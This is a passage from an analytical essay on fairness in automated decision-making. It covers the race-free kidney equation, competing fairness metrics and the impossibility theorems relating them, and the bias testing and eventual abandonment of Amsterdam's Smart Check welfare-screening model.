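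In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues published a replacement equation, fitted without race, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a task force of American kidney specialists recommended it. The following year the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's transplant rules, banned race-based estimates for placing patients on the waiting list. From January 2023, it gave transplant hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to credit them with the waiting time they had lost. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years, the Associated Press reported.

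The change passes the recurrence test better than the other two fixes because a national rule requires it. A hospital cannot quietly bring back the multiplier for transplant listing the way British police chiefs withdrew their stricter threshold.

The new formula for estimating kidney function has partly shifted the error to different people. Inker's team found that the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by only 0.5. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for everyone else. Non-Black patients may now qualify for the transplant waiting list somewhat late, while some Black patients may look too ill to take certain drugs or to donate a kidney to a relative. Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference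 between the groups, so better data can reduce this fault.

Restoring waiting time to some patients also moved others down the list, because there are not enough kidneys. This is not a displaced harm, because the patients who moved down had been ahead only as a result of the old formula, though that is little comfort to them and most had probably never heard of it.

The correction left much unchanged outside the waiting list. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. The correction did not help people whom no doctor had referred for a transplant. It also relied on old test results to determine when a patient would have qualified, so it left out anyone who had not been able to get tested.

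### Does every cause have a deeper one?

Someone could object that this search for causes stops too early. The health algorithm went wrong because of its label, and the label was misleading because hospitals spent less on Black patients. They spent less partly because of poverty and distrust. Some of that distrust goes back to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Poverty and racism have their own causes. Whichever cause a reformer addresses, a critic can point to an earlier one and call the remedy superficial.

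This argument applies to every remedy. By its logic, a vaccine is superficial because it doesn't fix bad housing, and a housing law is superficial because it doesn't raise low wages. If every remedy is superficial, calling one superficial gives no reason to choose a different one.

Woodward's account avoids the regress because it does not look for a deepest cause. The label and the spending gap are both real causes of the bias, but changing one may work more reliably than changing the other. In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when the surroundings change. The police rule in Florence was an unstable remedy because it depended on each detective's willingness to follow it. A new label does not depend on anyone's diligence in the same way, although it might need adjusting if doctors changed how they record illnesses.

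The right place to start also depends on who is acting. Young thought that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares some responsibility for changing it, but not equally. She suggested that people consider how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they already belong to a group that could act together. The manufacturer of the health software had more power over the label than anyone else but could do far less about distrust of doctors, so the label was the right place for it to start. The answer would be different for a hospital or a state government, which can pay for transport and recruit more Black doctors.

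However, asking who can act tends to favour the technical fix, because engineers can usually act sooner than anyone else. It also lets powerful institutions plead that a deeper change is beyond them. Young's question about what people could do if they organised helps a little. The recurrence test helps more, because when a harm keeps coming back, the people who chose the convenient remedy can no longer say it was enough, and responsibility passes to whoever can act next. This has begun to happen with wrongful arrests. Companies improved their software and at least one police department adopted a sensible rule, but innocent people still went to jail. Courts are now hearing the cases, and ID Tech reports that New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

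## Fairness as a mathematical condition

The hospital software ranked patients more fairly in tests once it had a better label. Often no better label exists, or the label is sound and the system still treats groups differently. Engineers then usually pick a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups, and adjust the system until the groups' results are close enough. Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics, but most of the debate concerns four.

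### Four definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, A is a person's group, which can be a or b. Y is 1 if the person turns out to have the property that the system predicts, such as repaying a loan, and 0 if not. D is 1 if the system makes a positive decision, such as approving the loan. A positive decision can be unwelcome; in a court, it may mean rating a defendant as high-risk. The vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a positive decision for a member of group a.

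Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The moral idea is that groups should share a benefit in proportion to their numbers, even if their past records differ, perhaps because discrimination produced those records. A looser version follows the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, relate the objection that an employer could satisfy this metric lazily, by choosing men carefully and women at random.

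Equalized odds requires equal error rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that people with the same actual outcome, y, run the same risk of a wrong prediction whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker metric, equal opportunity, which applies this condition only to y = 1. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but it doesn't require equal chances for people who would default.

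Predictive parity requires equal predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

A prediction should mean the same thing whoever it is about. If "high risk" were right 80% of the time for white defendants and 50% of the time for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same rating differently.

Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, concerns individuals. Let X be everything else the system knows about a person, and let D(A←b) be the decision that person would have received as a member of group b:

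P(D(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had their race or sex been different. Imagining that difference also means changing whatever their race or sex affected, such as the neighbourhood they grew up in. An engineer therefore needs a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. The simplest way to meet this condition is to use only facts that race or sex does not influence.

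Causal models are hard to justify, but they can distinguish cases that the first three metrics cannot. Those metrics need only a record of groups, decisions and outcomes, and Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases to show the limits of such a record. In one, the most accurate score relies on something like a great-great-grandfather's profession, which mainly indicates a person's race. In the other, it relies on income, which directly affects whether people repay. Most people would find the first score more objectionable, yet the two cases produce identical statistics, so no metric of this kind can tell them apart. A causal model can, but only because someone assumed the causal relationships when drawing it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach because it makes such assumptions explicit, which at least lets other people dispute them.

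### Why deleting race does not work

A simpler remedy would be to remove race or sex from the data. This fails when other features stand in for the missing one.

Deleting race from a model's inputs can create bias. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group. A model that uses each driver's race can subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving, which removes the unfairness in a simple linear version of the example.

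Real datasets contain many such stand-ins, or proxies, and several weak ones together can identify a person's group quite well. Deleting all of them is rarely practical, because many also carry legitimate information. Income is related to race in the United States, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it.

### Three places to intervene

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) sorts methods for reducing bias by whether they act before, during or after training.

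Before training, engineers can reweight the data. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described a well-known version in 2012. Suppose a company has records of 100 past applicants, half of them women, and hired 30 of the men but 10 of the women. It hired 40% overall, so it would have hired 20 of each if hiring had been unrelated to sex. Each record gets a weight equal to the expected number of records with its combination of sex and hiring outcome, divided by the actual number.

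| Past applicants | Actual number | Number expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Women hired | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The model then learns from data in which men and women succeed equally often. It may still favour men, because it can learn to penalise something more common among women, such as a career gap. Reweighting also treats the whole difference in hiring as a mistake, which is right if managers were prejudiced and wrong if, say, the women who applied had less experience.

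During training, engineers can add a constraint. A model normally learns by minimising its loss, a number that measures how costly its mistakes are. Engineers can tell it to minimise the loss while keeping the difference between groups below some limit, or they can combine the two in one objective:

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

Training minimises (1 − λ) × loss + λ × gap, where the gap is between the groups and the fairness weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a loss of 10 and a gap of 12, and another has a loss of 11 and a gap of 4. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 10.2 and 10.3, so training favours the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 10.4 and 9.6, so it favours the second. Somebody has to choose λ, because the mathematics doesn't determine which value is right.

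After training, engineers can set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. For equal opportunity, they use past cases with known outcomes to calculate the share of each group's good borrowers who would get a loan at every possible threshold. Then they pick a target share, say 70%, and find the threshold that produces it in each group. They repeat this for other targets and keep the most profitable one. Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because a single threshold per group usually cannot equalise both kinds of error. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds per group, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and deciding by a weighted coin toss in between.

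They tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. The table shows the profit under each rule as a share of what the lender could make with no restrictions.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

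With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white people who would not have defaulted. Requiring equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7%. These percentages depend on the break-even point and on an unusually broad definition of default, which counted a missed payment on any account, so they are more reliable for ranking the costs than for estimating their size.

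Separate thresholds are easy to apply and need no retraining, but they do not make the underlying score more accurate. Hardt and colleagues recommend them only when a lender can no longer get better data. Separate thresholds also explicitly treat people differently by race, which the law may not allow. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores in employment tests according to race or sex.

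### Why the metrics conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because ProPublica was measuring error rates and Northpointe was measuring predictive value.

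Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that this was no coincidence. Her argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the property. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with the property whom it misses. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct.

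In a group of N people, pN have the property, and the system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N of the others. Since a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So

FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

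If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ unless both are zero.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The system flags 400 of them, and because 80% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 100 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 200 people will reoffend. The system flags 160 of them and 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second.

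An engineer can equalise the false positive rates by giving up one of the other equalities, but this may greatly increase another kind of error. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, the system would miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%. In the Broward County data, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, Chouldechova found that the same approach would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to equalise the error rates and let the predictive values differ.

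Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate a probability. They required a score of, say, 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

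### What the theorem leaves open

Neither proof shows which metric is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending one. Amsterdam, for example, had to choose a metric itself when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

The conflict also does not excuse every gap, however large. If the system in the example improved to a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. They would still differ by a factor of four, but far fewer people would be harmed. So a company that cites the theorem to defend its error rates should also have to explain why its predictions are not more accurate.

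A difference in base rates also doesn't show that one group behaves worse than another, because the label records arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's, and this error will affect every metric that relies on the label.

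Kusner and colleagues think their approach makes the conflict irrelevant. They argue that if race affects outcomes only because society treats people unequally, a fair system should predict only the part of the outcome that race did not cause. By construction, that part has the same base rate in both groups. But a court that wants to know who will reoffend would instead get an estimate of who would have reoffended in a more equal society, and the estimate would depend on a causal model that nobody can fully check.

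### A lending rule that harms the borrowers it favours

All these metrics describe a single moment, but a loan changes the borrower's finances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. They used the same 2003 credit data as Hardt and colleagues, limited to Black and white people. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, and that the scores of people refused a loan don't change on average.

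Under these assumptions, a loan helps borrowers on average if their chance of repaying is above two in three. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs an 80% chance to break even, so it turns away some people whom a loan would probably help. Lending somewhat more to the disadvantaged group therefore raises that group's average score. If the bank keeps lowering the threshold, though, the new borrowers default so often that the average starts to fall.

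In the simulation with this fourfold loss, demographic parity required the bank to lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate, and the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on that group's scores as unrestricted profit-seeking, which did no harm. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously that even demographic parity did no harm.

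This simulation refutes the assumption that a fairness rule must help the group it is meant to protect. It does not show that any actual fair-lending rule has hurt anyone, because it uses invented score changes and covers a single round of lending. It also leaves out what might happen to people who are refused, such as borrowing from a more expensive lender. Liu and colleagues also found cases in which equal opportunity did harm and demographic parity did good, so switching metrics does not always prevent harm. Both rules look better when the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, because the bank then lends that group too little to begin with and can lend more before doing harm.

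They propose instead that the bank maximise the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. This is closer to what people presumably want from a fairness rule, but it requires a reliable forecast of how a loan will affect a borrower.

### Equality by making people worse off

In the example with 1,000 people in each group, the false positive rates were 20% and 5%. An engineer could equalise them by making the system wrongly flag 160 people in the second group instead of 40, but nobody in the first group would be better off.

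Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, a critical analysis of the field, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness measures lead to it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. They trace the problem to metrics that measure only how performance is distributed between groups, so that lowering performance for the better-off group counts as much as raising it for the worse-off group. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", and find that researchers do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They would rather start from the harms people suffer and try to reduce those.

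In the credit study by Hardt and colleagues, equalized odds forced the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose behaviour was hardest to predict, so good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues accept this partly because it gives the lender an incentive to improve. The lender loses money until it learns to predict the neglected group's behaviour better, and unlike the borrowers, it can improve those predictions.

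This defence is reasonable for a bank, which pays for its own bad predictions, but much weaker for a medical test. If a hospital equalised detection rates by missing more tumours in the group it served best, those patients would bear most of the harm. Scarcity also matters. When a company has ten jobs to fill, selecting fewer men means selecting more women, so someone gains from the change, whereas nobody gains when a hospital misses a tumour.

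In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) connect levelling down with delayed effects. They compare a rule that equalises the groups with one named after the philosopher John Rawls, which improves the position of the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. They also consider a lender that uses today's data to choose a compromise between its own costs and fairness, and ask whether giving fairness more weight would have turned out better, given how the loans later changed people's scores.

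Under the Rawlsian rule, a fairer policy can reduce both unfairness and the lender's costs if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person less costly to deal with next time than refusing would. Under the equalising rule, the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its losses on the advantaged group. In tests on credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than fairer ones when the lender bore costs only for the people it accepted.

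This does not contradict the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues, since both results depend on how a loan affects the borrower. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve because its applicants have become less creditworthy, which makes them easier to reject correctly.

### Is the problem drawn too narrowly?

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan accepts the mathematics of the incompatibility results but argues that the dilemma comes from looking only at the moment of decision. The proofs take as given that the groups have different base rates and that a bad rating will hurt people. Reformers can try to change both, by reducing the inequality behind the base rates and making unfavorable decisions less harmful. Courts could, for example, jail fewer defendants awaiting trial, whatever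 their scores.

Chouldechova mentions a case that supports him. American federal courts use another risk score, the PCRA, to help decide who should get support to avoid reoffending. The identity applies to the PCRA as much as to COMPAS, so its error rates can be just as unequal. But the inequality matters much less, because a false positive means unnecessary help instead of unnecessary jail.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) makes a similar complaint about the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a model agrees with past labels. If a bank's records mark qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that copies the records will seem accurate but be wrong about those people. A fairer model might make more accurate predictions yet score lower against those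 labels. Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "the cost of fairness" because it implies that only fairness needs defending, when one could equally speak of the cost of accuracy.

The best defence of the metrics is that they reveal trade-offs that existed anyway. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a panel of human judges. Judges presumably made unequal mistakes long before COMPAS, but these were much harder to show without numerical scores. Hardt and colleagues regard their own metric as a way to find possible problems, not as proof that a system is fair.

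Green is right that a metric cannot show whether a decision should carry such high stakes. But his remedies take time, and some decisions, such as who gets a place in a care programme when places are limited, will always disappoint somebody. As long as base rates differ, whoever makes those decisions has to accept some inequality in the errors, and it is better to choose that inequality knowingly.

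### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

Every group metric compares people by race, sex or some other protected trait, so calculating one requires data on that trait. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe note in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that collecting this data may be illegal. Laws that forbid collecting it in order to prevent discrimination can therefore make discrimination harder to detect.

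In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a company can test for bias against women much more easily than for bias against Muslims.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, process these kinds of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, document why it needed them and delete them once it had corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission, with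 safeguards, to all AI systems and to the organisations that use them as well as those that build them. That would help employers that buy hiring software and want to check it for bias on their own applicants.

A company that is allowed to use sensitive data may still not have it. Many companies have never asked their customers about ethnicity, and people who fear discrimination have good reason not to answer. Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses introduces errors, which may be worst for the people the fairness test is supposed to protect.

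A fairness test needs more data when it covers more than one trait. Bian and You list 20 fairness measures, of which only three are expressly defined for several protected traits at once. Checking one trait at a time can miss disparities between combinations of traits. An employer that hired only Black men and white women, in equal numbers from equal pools, could satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while never hiring a Black woman. To detect this, the employer would need to know each applicant's race and sex, and have enough applicants in each combination for the selection rates to be reliable. In a group of 20 people, a single decision changes the selection rate by five percentage points.

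## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city chose a fairness metric, reweighted the training data to meet it, and tested the model on real applicants, then abandoned the project. It also let journalists investigate what had happened. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, concludes that Amsterdam failed despite following all the advice in the "Responsible AI playbook".

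The city had good reason to be careful. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities had introduced a program that scored childcare-benefit claims for risk and gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, an official had to review each flagged claim but never learned the reason for the score. The authorities stopped families' benefits and demanded money back, and as a result some families fell into debt and others lost their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years and that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted an applicant's education, neighbourhood, gender and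 children as risk factors.

### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. The city hoped it would send fewer people to the investigators, catch more real errors among those it sent, and treat groups more fairly than the caseworkers did. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

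The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56, but it could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

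The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical analysis behind the journalism, points out two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were also investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Applicants whom nobody had suspected were largely missing from the data.

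### One model, biased in both directions

The first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group it wronged depended on the metric.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among people not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
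| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged than those who were. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

These figures also reveal the base rates. If p is the share of a group that is investigation worthy, then

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

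For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68/43.88, or 0.403, so the base rate p is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 13.70/25.86, or 0.530, so p is about 47%. With base rates this far apart and a model this inaccurate, the fairness metrics could not all be equal for the two groups.

As with arrest records, the gap does not show that non-Dutch applicants cheated more. Caseworkers may have judged them more harshly, or referred them for different reasons. The label covered mistakes as well as fraud, and people filling in a form in their second language may make more mistakes.

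The city decided to equalise the share of all members of each group who were wrongly flagged. An investigation is a burden on someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted that burden to fall equally on each group. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

This is a sensible reason, but the measure does not quite match it. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch level of 13.70% and base rates had stayed the same, a non-Dutch applicant who was not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The burden would be equal per member of each group but not per innocent person. The city's measure is easier to calculate, though, because it requires investigators to check only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged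 people had nothing wrong with their applications.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a model. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

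To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

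Other gaps grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the team to drop age and several other variables. But in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, which it thought disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to, for example, migrant women in certain postcodes.

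The live pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model's bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

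### Why did the bias reverse?

Nobody has established the cause, but one plausible explanation is that the population changed. The team had calculated its weights from people the city had chosen to investigate, while in the pilot the model scored all applicants. Weights that balance the errors in one population can overcorrect in another.

Some of the measured bias may also come from the labels. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator finds nothing worth pursuing, so the measurement depends on the investigators as well as the model. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, more of those groups' flags would have counted as wrong even if the model had treated everyone alike. The caseworkers' earlier errors followed the same pattern, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

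Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising given that over half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious. Raising it would have been easy and would have reduced the number of investigations. But a low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and a difference that large would occur about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same ratio would mean about 293 women and 240 men, which is very unlikely to be chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. That would have helped to show whether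 the difference was real, but it would have exposed more applicants to being wrongly flagged.

Whatever the cause, the reweighting fails the displacement test, because it removed one disparity from the test results but others appeared among women, Dutch nationals and parents.

### Does improving one metric always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off between definitions of fairness when it says that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The theorem rules out full equality on certain sets of metrics, but it does not prevent an engineer from narrowing several gaps at once.

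A hypothetical better model is used on 1,000 people in each group, with the same base rates as before. It flags 520 non-Dutch people, 165 of them wrongly, and 390 Dutch people, 130 of them wrongly.

| Measure | Gap in the first model (percentage points) | Gap in the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 13.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.6 |
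| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With the imagined model, every gap shrinks and fewer people in either group face a needless investigation. It also finds about as many real problems among non-Dutch applicants as the first model did, and about 50 more among Dutch applicants. It would have to predict better to do this, probably by using better data, which reweighting does not supply. Some gaps did grow in Amsterdam, as the reporters say, but this particular correction caused that growth, which was not mathematically inevitable.

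### The city's account

The city describes the pilot more favourably in its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, where it dates the pilot from April to August. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings, because if investigations increased and the share that found something barely changed, the number of false positives must have risen. The two accounts would conflict less if the city meant the proportion of false positives, as it did when it stated the pilot's goal.

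They disagree less about bias. De Koning told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and the summary gives much the same reason for Groot Wassink's decision. The city council endorsed the decision the following April.

The reporters' evidence has limits. Data-protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust these numbers, although it saw no sign of tampering. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the figures it gave the reporters for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its bias report. The totals also cover only one trait at a time, so they cannot show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening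 during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

Ending the pilot put the caseworkers back in charge, and they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025. Still, Groot Wassink was right to stop the pilot. The caseworkers' bias needed correcting, but it did not justify using a model that the city could not vouch for.

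### Looking for the cause first

Amsterdam reweighted its data without knowing why the two groups' base rates differed. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that debiasing usually has this weakness. She concludes that optimising a model under a fairness constraint does not effectively prevent discrimination unless someone has first analysed the root cause of the difference.

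She argues that the same gap in error rates can have several causes, each with its own remedy. If the model predicts poorly for one group, engineers need more data about that group or more informative features. If the labels reflect prejudice, equalising the errors may not help the right people. An employer may suspect that past managers rejected good candidates unfairly, but the records do not show which ones, so a corrected model will find them only by luck. Better labels require new assessments by better-trained staff. If the data cover only people whom officials chose to check, the organisation usually has to investigate a random sample. Inspectors sometimes resist this because most people in the sample will have done nothing wrong.

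Some differences reflect real inequality, and the best remedy for these may have nothing to do with the model. One official Weerts interviewed described groups who were checked more often because they had sent in the wrong information or did not know they owed a payment. Explaining the rules more clearly could prevent the problem. In Amsterdam, a simpler application form might have helped in a similar way.

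None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to. The interviews show that the methods are unpopular there, but they don't show that the methods fail. Her case against them rests mainly on reasoning and earlier research. Smart Check supports that case but doesn't prove it, because no one ran a version with better labels for comparison.

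In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts says she partly agrees with Amnesty International that the Dutch government should perhaps stop using algorithms to look for fraud. But she is "still an engineer at heart" and thinks some uses should be possible if done properly. She adds that doing it properly is so expensive that preventing fraud in the first place might make more sense.

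The institute's guidance, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), says that an organisation may not use an algorithm if it cannot correct an unjustified over-selection of a protected group. When the statistics are uncertain, it advises leaving out the doubtful variable.

### After Smart Check

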